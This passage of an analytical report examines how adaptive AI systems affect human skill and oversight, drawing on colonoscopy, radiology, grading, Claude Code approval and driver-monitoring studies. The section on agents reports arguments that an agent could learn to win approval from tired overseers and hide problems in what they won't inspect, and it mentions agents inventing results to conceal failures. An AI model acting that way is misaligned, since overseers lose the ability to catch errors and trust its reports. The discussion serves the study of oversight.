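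In a reply under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure how well doctors exposed the lining, so it can't show whether attention moved there or simply fell. Levartovsky and Kopylov are more worried. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, and warn that trainees might never learn to search properly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori reply to these letters that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

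However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary in *Endoscopy*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal that doctors learn from working with such software.

Short experiments can randomly assign people to use AI, which avoids most of these problems. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine can measurably erode problem-solving skills* describes experiments in which people used an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. Afterwards, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone from the start. One task was solving fraction problems. Ten minutes is too short to forget how to work with fractions, so the more likely explanations are that they had missed some practice during the session and had become less willing to struggle with a problem.

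The kind of help an AI gives may also affect reliance. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared a chatbot that gave instructions, one that gave answers and one that gave both. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), Spatola reports that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. This finding is more directly relevant to checking than the fraction experiment because it concerns people's ability to notice an AI's errors while they are still using it.

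### A decline that good results can hide

People may not notice that their skills have declined. MIT Media Lab's *Your brain on AI* describes a study in which people who had used AI to identify fake news became 15% worse at doing so without it than they had been before, although about a quarter of them said they felt better at it.

Hospital records can be just as misleading if they begin after AI is introduced. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it. A hospital that began keeping records at that point would conclude that AI raised detection by about three percentage points. But the rate before AI was introduced was 28.4%, so detection with AI was no better than it had been before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in the same way, because the doctors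 in the comparison group had also been using it.

An adaptive system can hide a person's loss of skill more thoroughly than a non-adaptive one because it compensates for the loss. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of a certain kind of image and the software on 88%, so the software sends these images to her. Over two years of mostly accepting the software's suggestions on other work, her accuracy on these images falls to 80%, and the software starts handling them itself. The department's results would show a drop of only two points, from 90% to 88%, although her accuracy has dropped ten. Her decline would become obvious only when the software failed or was given a new kind of case, and she would then be a much weaker replacement than the hospital expected.

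Yet the same system may hold the best record of her decline, because it has to estimate her accuracy to decide who should read each image. Whether anyone notices the decline depends largely on whether the hospital keeps her old estimates, shows them to her and still sends her enough images to keep the current estimate reliable. If the system stored only the latest estimate, it would adjust to her loss of skill without recording it.

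### How adaptation could help or harm

Adaptation can weaken the incentive to check even when it removes errors. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example, who spends two minutes on each check, receives 100 suggestions from the software, ten of them wrong. She checks them all. Late in the day, the software predicts that she will start accepting wrong advice, so it withholds its 20 least certain suggestions, including eight of the wrong ones, and leaves her to decide those cases. Two of the remaining 80 suggestions are wrong. That is one in 40, below the one in 30 that makes checking worthwhile, so she stops checking them and both errors get through.

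The software could instead use its estimates to direct her attention. Suppose 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, and the software can mark 100 as doubtful, including 15 of the wrong ones. Checking all 1,000 would take her 2,000 minutes and save 1,200, while checking only the marked 100 would take 200 minutes and save 900. This is close to Bastani and Cachon's advice that an AI should be predictably weak at some tasks instead of slightly unreliable at all of them. The other five errors would still get through, because they are among the 900 outputs she would no longer have a reason to check.

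Planted errors can more generally restore the incentive to check. Yin and colleagues propose replacing a small share of the AI's outputs with deliberate mistakes and paying a person a bonus for each one they correct. The person's incentive then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than on how rarely the AI fails. Their scheme plants errors at a fixed rate, but an adaptive version could plant more when a person starts accepting outputs without checking them.

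A few experiments have tested adaptation directly with people. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, counter-arguments and forced pauses reduced over-reliance when people's trust was high. In-car systems similarly alert drivers who look away from the road. But participants in the trust experiments worked through only 30 problems, so the results can't show whether people would still read the counter-arguments after several months, or would come to rely on the system's prompts to know when to think.

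The evidence on preserving skill is less encouraging, since the advantage of Buçinca and colleagues' teaching policy did not appear again in their larger experiment. A simpler change, having the AI ask guiding questions, may do more. MIT News reports that in the fake-news study, this style was associated with better unaided judgement later, although it slowed people down at first.

The older experiments that handed manual work back to operators come closest to testing whether adaptation can make up for lost practice, and some found that operators retained their skills better. A hospital that did the same would have to let a radiologist read some images on which the software is more accurate. If she is right on 80% of them and the software on 88%, each hundred images of practice would result in about eight extra errors, unless the software also read them and someone resolved the disagreements.

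## How adaptation changes the quality of human oversight

An adaptive system affects how well people can detect and correct errors, because it determines which cases they see, when they see them and what appears on their screens. A radiologist who keeps all her skill can still be a poor overseer if the software never shows her the images it gets wrong.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

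Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person is an effective overseer if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. How much of each she needs depends on the setting.

The radiologist has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with only a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Adaptation can create pseudo-options by changing when a person reviews the system's output. Suppose the software predicts that the radiologist is too tired to improve on its readings, so it sends its reports straight to the surgeons and lists them for her to review in the morning. She can still reject a report, but the surgeon may already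 have operated. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes asking a person after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would stop it. Selecting cases for review can help. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that sets aside applicants whom the AI evaluated in an obviously fair way, so the reviewer has far fewer cases to examine. She then knows more about those cases but nothing about the rest, so she depends on the tool to recognise fairness correctly. If the selection also depends on a model of her performance, she may not know why her workload changes. Fewer cases could mean that few of the AI's evaluations were uncertain, or that the model predicted she would perform poorly.

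Sterz and colleagues also recommend letting overseers slow a system down or have it display more information. Overseers can then make these changes when they need them, whereas an adaptive system makes them automatically and may get the overseer's needs wrong.

An overseer has self-control when she can decide on an action and carry it through, which she can't do if her attention has gone. Sterz and colleagues mention a job overseeing autonomous vehicles where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Adaptation can help most here, since software that detects flagging attention could send her cases more slowly or suggest a break.

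Overseers have fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risks they are there to watch for. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after every override may let wrong outputs stand. A performance model can have the same effect. If a radiologist knows that the software lowers its estimate of her accuracy whenever a later test proves her override wrong, she has a reason to override only when she is certain. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, recommends making the work motivating and satisfying so that overseers are more likely to want to do it well. Constant scoring by the system they oversee could easily reduce that motivation.

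### Measuring what an overseer catches

Oversight is partly a task of detecting the AI's errors. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit. Accepting a wrong output is a miss, which is a case of over-reliance, and rejecting a correct output is a false alarm, which is a case of under-reliance.

Many organisations can easily count how often people override a system, but the override rate mixes these outcomes together:

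override rate = pH + (1 − p)F,

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong, H is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects and F is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. Two hospitals can have the same rate for opposite reasons. For simplicity, suppose neither overseer raises any false alarms:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Good software, attentive overseer | Poor software, inattentive overseer |
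|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Share she catches | 90% | 18% |
| Errors caught | 18 | 18 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors left | 2 | 82 |

A falling override rate is ambiguous, because the software may have improved or the overseer may have stopped checking. To tell these apart, a hospital needs some outputs for which it knows the right answer. It could plant errors, or have a second person independently check a sample of the outputs the overseer accepted. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery from errors, not just whether the system has an approval step.

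### When software chooses the cases to review

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. An overseer can read all 1,000, or a router (software that selects cases for review) can send her 200 that it flags as doubtful. The shorter list gives her more time for each case, so she catches a larger share of the errors it contains.

| | Reads all 1,000 | Reads the 200 selected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors among the cases she reads | 50 | 35 |
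| Share she catches | 60% | 80% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 28 |
| Errors she reads but misses | 20 | 7 |
| Errors nobody reads | 0 | 15 |
| Errors left | 20 | 22 |

With the router, she reads 800 fewer cases and misses two more errors. She finds 14 errors for every 100 cases she reads, up from three. Most hospitals would probably accept this trade-off if the errors are minor or she has other patients waiting.

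The reviewer catches 28 of the 35 errors that the router sends her, seven more than if she had read everything. But she catches none of the other 15, nine of which she would otherwise have caught, so she catches two fewer overall. Selective review catches more errors than full review only if the share of errors the router sends her, multiplied by the share of those she catches, exceeds the share she would catch by reading everything. Here 70% × 80% is 56%, below the 60% she would catch with full review. For selective review to match that, the router would have to send her 75% of the errors, or she would have to catch about 86% of those it sends.

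Unlike the seven errors she misses, the 15 that nobody reads are likely to be cases where the software was confident and wrong. If most of them were fractures in young children, an overseer who read everything would have a fair chance of noticing the pattern and reporting it. With the router, she would never see one, and her override rate would not reflect them. Choosing cases for oversight therefore differs from choosing cases to defer, because an overseer also has to read some cases that the software would not defer.

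Some of the improvement from 60% to 80% could also come from greater suspicion, because a person who knows that the software has picked out doubtful cases may reject outputs more readily. Suppose she wrongly rejected 2% of correct outputs, or 19, when she read everything. If she reaches 80% only by lowering her threshold, the formulas for d′ and c given earlier imply that she will reject about 7% of the correct outputs on her list, or 12 of 165. If she rejects fewer than that, the shorter list has made her better at telling errors from correct outputs. A hospital that counted only the errors she caught couldn't tell whether she had become better at this or only more suspicious.

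She could use some of the time saved to read a random sample of the cases the router did not send her. A sample of 200 would contain about four of the 15 unseen errors. If she caught 80% of those, about 19 errors would be left in total, and she would have read 400 cases instead of 1,000. Fewer than one in 50 of these cases contains an error, so her attention might slip. But even if she caught only 60% of the errors in the sample, the result would be as good as reading everything. The sample would also let the hospital estimate how many errors the router misses, which it can't do from the cases the router selects.

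If a router adapts to a reviewer's fatigue by halving her list of images in the late afternoon, more of the software's errors will go unreviewed, because the software is no more accurate at that hour. Patients with afternoon appointments then get less human review because of the reviewer's estimated fatigue, even though their images are no easier to read.

### How the label on an output changes what experts correct

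The way an output is presented also affects the share of errors an overseer catches. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers got an exercise that deserved 8 and the others got one that deserved 2, so the mark was always wrong. Teachers were randomly assigned to be told that the mark came from a colleague or from an algorithmic grading system. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark before giving their own.

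When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if the harsh mark was labelled as coming from a human, and 1.6 points if it was labelled as coming from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points (22%) larger under the AI label. Teachers were therefore more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand if they thought it came from an AI.

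When the mark was too lenient, Goulas and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels. However, the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect of 0.3 points in the same direction, so the label may still have made a difference.

The label mattered less than the wrong mark. The original mark was three points too low, and on average teachers corrected only about half of that error, whichever label they saw. Some may have disagreed that each answer was worth two points, but many probably stayed close to the 5 because they had seen it. Sterz and colleagues describe this kind of anchoring as a threat to epistemic access, and suggest showing the output only after the overseer has formed her own judgment.

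Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to how competent the AI seemed. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because teachers gave the ratings after choosing their marks and may have been justifying them. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that teachers deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

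The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though some differences between groups were too uncertain to rely on. Hospitals and schools might well pick such people to oversee AI.

The AI in this experiment did not adapt, and each teacher marked only one exercise, without the time pressure of real marking. The findings are still relevant to adaptive systems, which often change how they present their advice. If a change as small as the name of the grader affects which errors people correct, an overseer may catch errors at a different rate when the display changes. The direction of the error also matters, so a school that tested its teachers only with planted marks that were too generous would have missed the problem.

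### Errors that the person and the AI share

An overseer may be very accurate alone and still catch few of the AI's errors if the same cases mislead both. Suppose a radiologist working alone misreads 10% of images, and the software misreads 50 in 1,000. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will read 45 of those 50 correctly and can catch the errors. If both struggle with faint fractures, she might misread half of the 50 and catch only 25. In Bondi and colleagues' study of wildlife photographs, people also misjudged about half of the difficult images that the software had got wrong.

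When a person and an AI rely on the same evidence, their agreement is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose a shadow on an image leads a radiologist to put the odds of a fracture at four to one, or 80%, and the software also reports 80%. If the software used independent evidence, the combined odds would be 16 to one, or 94%. But if it is responding to the same shadow, its agreement adds no information and the odds are still four to one. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating the two estimates as independent. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who takes her wrong diagnosis as verified because the AI agrees with it.

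A group led from MIT has worked out when this mistake makes people less accurate than they would be alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, divide the effect of AI advice into the value of the information it adds and the loss from using it badly. Advice does harm when the loss is larger. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the model to include trust. They represent evidence as a set of equally informative clues, some of which the person and the AI share. Let h be the number of clues the person has, a the number the AI has, and λ the share of the AI's clues that she already has. If she ignores the overlap and gives the AI's evidence full weight, their formula for accuracy implies that the advice makes her worse when

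a / h < 2λ − 1.

For example, suppose she has ten clues and the AI has five, four of which are also hers. Then a / h is 0.5 and 2λ − 1 is 0.6, so the advice lowers her accuracy even though it contains one new clue. If she is right 80% of the time alone, her accuracy with the AI falls to 79.7%, whereas using all eleven clues correctly would raise it to 81.1%. This loss is small, and the greater danger for oversight is probably false confidence, because someone who believes a second source has confirmed her reading has less reason to look again.

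Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or a weaker language model, Llama-3.1-8b. Help from the AI raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. But people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and GPT-4o alone did better than people using it. In a simulation, correcting their trust raised accuracy by another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama.

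These data give clear evidence that people underused the AI and much weaker evidence that they counted shared evidence twice. The overlap between people's evidence and the AI's was fairly small, so Kong and colleagues could not estimate precisely how well people recognised it. In their model, low trust also protects against double-counting. At the level of trust they measured, advice could worsen the judgement of someone who ignores the overlap only if she already had more than about 86% of the AI's evidence. Encouraging people to trust a system more may therefore expose them to shared errors that their scepticism had limited.

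Adaptation can increase or reduce the overlap between the AI's mistakes and the overseer's. Software that learns from a radiologist's past readings may pick up her mistakes, and the agree-or-complement system would copy her confident ones by design. Kong and colleagues instead recommend training an AI to supply what the person lacks. They show that this can improve joint accuracy even if the AI itself becomes no more accurate. It should also help an overseer, since she and the AI would be less likely to fail on the same cases.

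### Agents that ask for approval

People who use software agents have to oversee actions as well as answers. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can change files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and it originally asked for permission before doing so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Programmers could avoid the prompts by isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, which takes work to set up and maintain, or by turning off all permission checks, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

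In auto mode, a program called a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether each action is too risky to allow. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the user eventually gets a prompt. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that manual review can become a habit. The approval rate alone can't show this, for the same reason that a low override rate can't. As Anthropic acknowledges, most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, which an attentive person would also approve.

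Hyrax describes Anthropic's data from a test in which human testers and a classifier reviewed commands known to be dangerous. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

These figures are strong evidence that people are poor at reviewing a long series of prompts, although people may be more careful with their own files than in a test. They are weaker evidence about the classifier because they don't include false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, but the company is assessing its own product.

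The classifier would also have allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. A programmer using auto mode would normally get no prompt for these, so they correspond to the 15 unseen errors in the routing example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is unclear or when it lacks context about the user's computer systems. The programmer often has that context. For example, the classifier may classify a command to delete a folder as routine when the programmer knows that the folder holds the only copy of a client's data.

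Anthropic describes auto mode as judging the action rather than the person, so it is selective but not adaptive. An adaptive version could account for the decline in detection over a session, for instance by asking about the most serious actions while the programmer is fresh. But even at the early detection rate of 17%, about five in six dangerous commands got through. Asking fewer questions at better times wouldn't be enough unless the questions also helped her recognise the danger.

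An AI system could ask users to approve larger decisions, such as plans. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and infers that programmers read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. This may be right, but a programmer can reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans she would catch. The agent may also run unsafe commands while carrying out a good plan, and she may not look closely at what it does once she has approved the plan.

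### Whether agents wear down the people who oversee them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build and deploy agents makes the people overseeing them worse at oversight. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, checking its results and anticipating harm. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she falls back on quick judgements, such as assuming the agent will do what its plan says, and finds it hard to return to careful thought in the middle of a task. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill and the knowledge of the situation that she would need to step in.

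Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign of an agent's good work. A tired overseer approves a plan if it reads smoothly, so training on her approvals rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These encourage the next person to check even less carefully. This happens whenever winning approval becomes easier than doing the work correctly, even if no developer intends it.

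An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect would be even more dangerous. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it could choose its plans, explanations or timing to hide problems from her. It would then be exploiting variability in her performance to get approvals that she would not give on reflection, and a performance model built to protect her from overload would let it predict what she won't inspect. The researchers suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

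The evidence for these steps is uneven. The fall in blocked commands over a session supports the claim about fatigue. The training loop is a plausible hypothesis, but Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment in which an agent trained on tired people's approvals became harder to oversee. They cite work showing that agents sometimes conceal failures by inventing results or files, which is a reason for concern but doesn't show that agents time their concealment for when a person is less attentive.

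Some people expect users to oversee agents better as they get used to them, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Neither side has long-term data, and a decline in oversight within one session can't show whether the same person would do better after a year.

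Mitchell and colleagues think that better explanations and activity logs would help an overseer who has run out of attention, but they point out that reading an explanation also takes attention, and that she may accept a mistake because the explanation is persuasive. Others are more optimistic and think these measures would solve the problem.

Selective review is the most direct answer to a shortage of attention, and Mitchell and colleagues support a form of it. They describe expert attention as scarce and recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, automating checks that need no judgement, and reviewing related actions together instead of one at a time. Anthropic's reasoning for auto mode is similar. Mitchell and colleagues object to systems that present information to suit the agent's own process instead of helping a person understand what is happening and stay alert.

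How the system selects cases for review also affects what the overseer can know about the actions she isn't shown. If a programmer sets a rule that the agent must ask before deleting anything outside one folder, she knows which deletions she won't see and can change the rule. If a classifier makes the selection, she has only a rough idea of what it will allow without asking her. If the selection also depends on a model of her attention, what the system allows changes during the day, and she is least likely to notice the change when the system has correctly judged that she is tired.

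## Driver monitoring as a case in everyday use

Many drivers already use a system that adjusts to signs of their attention. A partly automated car maintains its speed, following distance and lane position, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when the automation can't handle a situation. The car is an adaptive system with a simple performance model: it estimates whether the driver is paying attention and warns her if she doesn't seem to be. It tries to get an inattentive driver to focus again, whereas the radiology software in the earlier examples takes work away from a tired person.

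### From a missed nudge to a lockout

Tesla's Autopilot monitors the driver and responds to what it detects. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports on a study of the system in 2020 Model 3 cars, conducted for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A sensor in the steering wheel measured turning force. If it detected none for a while, the car's screen showed a small icon of grey hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, the hands turned red, the light flashed faster and a tone sounded, first once and then twice. The tone then became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver could not use automated steering for the rest of the drive.

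Warnings usually start gently because a startled driver may swerve or brake hard. Sound comes next because a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss a message on a screen. The slowdown and lockout are for drivers who ignore the earlier warnings. Autopilot could also skip stages, depending on what the driver was doing and what was happening on the road. Carmakers don't publish the exact rules, so drivers have to learn them from experience.

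### What the sensors detect and miss

Some cars measure the force on the steering wheel, others detect a hand touching it, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes or head. All of these sensors record behaviour, and Mueller and colleagues point out that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

A force sensor doesn't even detect hands very well. In the Autopilot study, 14 people drove a little over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the driver had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of these, but was apparently not moving it enough. If the sensor is meant to detect hands, those warnings were false alarms, and even a better sensor would produce many of them if drivers were attentive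 most of the time. The sensor also makes the more dangerous error of passing an inattentive driver, such as one who nudges the wheel with one hand while reading a message on her phone.

A camera could detect a driver reading her phone, but not one who looks at the road while thinking about something else. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous, as it often is for someone supervising automation. A driver may also see and recognise a hazard but do nothing because she expects the car to deal with it.

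### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what drivers do when a very reliable system fails to act. Their 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs didn't involve developing automation. Each spent 30 minutes on a test track behind the wheel of a car that steered itself almost flawlessly while following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane. This left about three seconds before a collision, although participants could have glimpsed the object from a curve more than ten seconds earlier.

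The researchers told the first 30 participants that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but that they should still supervise it, and gave them no reminders to pay attention. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at least once, and the longest glance away lasted 39.6 seconds. One was asleep when the object appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one person steered before it did.

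For the other 76 participants, the car neither braked nor gave a warning about the object. The researchers gave them fuller instructions and reminded them to watch the road:

| Participants | Instructions | Reminders | Hit the object |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duty to supervise | Eyes | 5 (31%) |
| 30 | Half-hour class with videos of situations that require the driver to act | Eyes | 7 (23%) |
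| 30 | The same class | Eyes and hands | 9 (30%) |
| 76 | | | 21 (28%) |

The class, which most participants attended between a day and two weeks before the drive, explained that the car does not detect objects on the road and that the driver must brake or steer around them. More than a quarter of those who took it still hit the object. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the class or the hands-on-wheel reminder, but neither came close to solving the problem.

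The reminders did change where people looked. None of the 16 participants in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. But they looked away more often than the first 30 had, an average of 664 times an hour compared with 566, so the share of time they spent watching the road rose only from 78.8% to 81.6%. A poor sensor can't explain the collisions, because a person in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders by hand.

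The better explanation is that drivers expected the car to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who hit the object rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the rest. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been justifying what they had done. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drives in more detail and found that only drivers with high trust crashed. Requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers react earlier.

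Even an obvious failure did not reliably correct people's expectations. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 participants did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

Victor and colleagues emphasise that people crashed with their eyes on the object, but gaze still had some value as a warning sign. In each five-second interval of the final 15 seconds of the third experiment, 38% to 56% of the drivers who crashed looked away at least once, compared with 7% to 25% of the others. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis by Tivesten and colleagues in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road earlier in the drive. A car that kept a record of the whole drive could perhaps identify some of the people at risk. But another reminder to look ahead would not tell them that the car would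 not brake, which was the information they most needed.

The 28% doesn't show how often drivers would crash on real roads. Participants had test staff in the car and no other traffic around them, and some said that hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Nobody faced the same object while driving without automation, so the experiment can't show how many of the collisions the automation caused.

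Keeping their hands on the wheel may matter more when drivers have almost no time to react. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which the automation reached its limit in a curve. All 32 participants entered the oncoming lane, partly because they first had to get their hands back on the wheel. A driver whose hands were already on the wheel would save that time, but only if she realised that she had to steer.

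### What drivers learn in a month

The Volvo participants drove for half an hour, which is too short to show what happens as drivers get used to the reminders. Two studies by IIHS and MIT, each a month long, followed people who used a partly automated car as if it were their own.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist to 29 drivers around Boston. Software updates during the study divided them into three groups. The table shows how much of their highway driving they spent on distracting tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone:

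| Group | No automation, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | No automation, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| After a steering update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After steering and reminder updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

IIHS's summary that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it is true only of the second half of the month. In the first half, the first two groups were distracted less often with it. They seem to have started cautious and then relaxed. The evidence for this change is thin, because the figures for weeks 3–4 come from only 1.0 hour of driving with Pilot Assist in the first group and 0.6 hours in the second.

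The third group used Pilot Assist much more, for 25.9 hours in all, and was distracted for about a third of that time from the start. It was also the only group whose reminders became more urgent through colour and sound. This doesn't establish that the stronger reminders increased distraction, because Reagan and colleagues had also recruited people who drove more on highways for this group, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation. The result does show that drivers can be distracted much of the time despite escalating reminders.

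The Autopilot study shows more directly how people learn to work around an alarm. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while escalations to a stronger warning fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond just in time to avoid the stronger warning. They also spent more of the period around each alert looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel. After an alert stopped, they took their hands off again sooner. A carmaker that tracked only escalations would have seen a large improvement and missed these other changes.

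This is an example of adverse adaptation, in which people respond to a safety measure in a way that cancels some of its benefit. An alarm can enforce only what its sensor measures, so if nudging the steering wheel always silences it, drivers learn to do that. Suppose a car warns its driver after 15 seconds without a glance at the road, and she has learned to look up for three seconds at each warning. She avoids a follow-up warning but watches the road for only three seconds in every 18. Shortening the limit to five seconds would raise this to three seconds in every eight. Her lapses would also be shorter, a real gain, but she would still look away most of the time.

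Mueller and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same behaviour, that if drivers learn whatever an alarm enforces, a better alarm could teach them better habits. Their evidence is limited to 14 drivers, one of whom accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. They also analysed video only from around the alerts, so they can't tell whether attention declined during the rest of the driving.

Lockouts also happen in everyday driving. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, about 40% of people who used Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise reported that the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not come back on. The survey paper, *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, reports that 42% of Autopilot users and 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their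 system as self-driving, compared with 12% of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. System design may explain part of this gap, but the three groups also differed in other ways, including age.

### Safety ratings and vehicle rules

IIHS rates the safeguards in these systems as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hand position, use visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It must not prevent or discourage the driver from steering, and it must not work when automatic emergency braking or the lane departure system is switched off.

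IIHS's *partial automation safeguards* rated none of 14 systems good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. On driver monitoring alone, two were acceptable, four marginal and eight poor. The ratings cover cars from model years 2021 to 2024 and assess design, not crashes. IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer.

Letting drivers steer alongside the automation may help with the problem of expectation, because they still do part of the driving. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that drivers with such systems are more inclined to take an active role.

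The EU's General Safety Regulation requires distraction warnings in cars with or without automation, from July 2024 for new models and from July 2026 for all new cars. At 50 km/h or more, the system must warn a driver who looks away from the road, for example at a phone in her lap, for about 3.5 seconds. The reminders in the second Volvo experiment used almost the same limit, 3.4 seconds for a single look away. They shortened drivers' glances but did not correct their belief that the car would brake, and there is little reason to expect the legally required warnings to do more.

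Pipkorn and colleagues describe a 2017 United Nations rule for automated steering that required a visual warning after 15 seconds with hands off the wheel and an audible one after 30. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, took effect in September 2024. It requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement, including gaze, and to escalate its warnings if the driver stays disengaged.

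The United States does not apply the UN rules and relies heavily on recalls and investigations. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the federal road safety regulator questioned whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla issued a software update with more alerts, and in April 2024 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

Investigators also have to establish what the driver did. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla hit a Texas family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot. A count of crashes involving Autopilot could include this one, although an attention reminder might have made no difference.

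### Divided fault in Benavides v. Tesla

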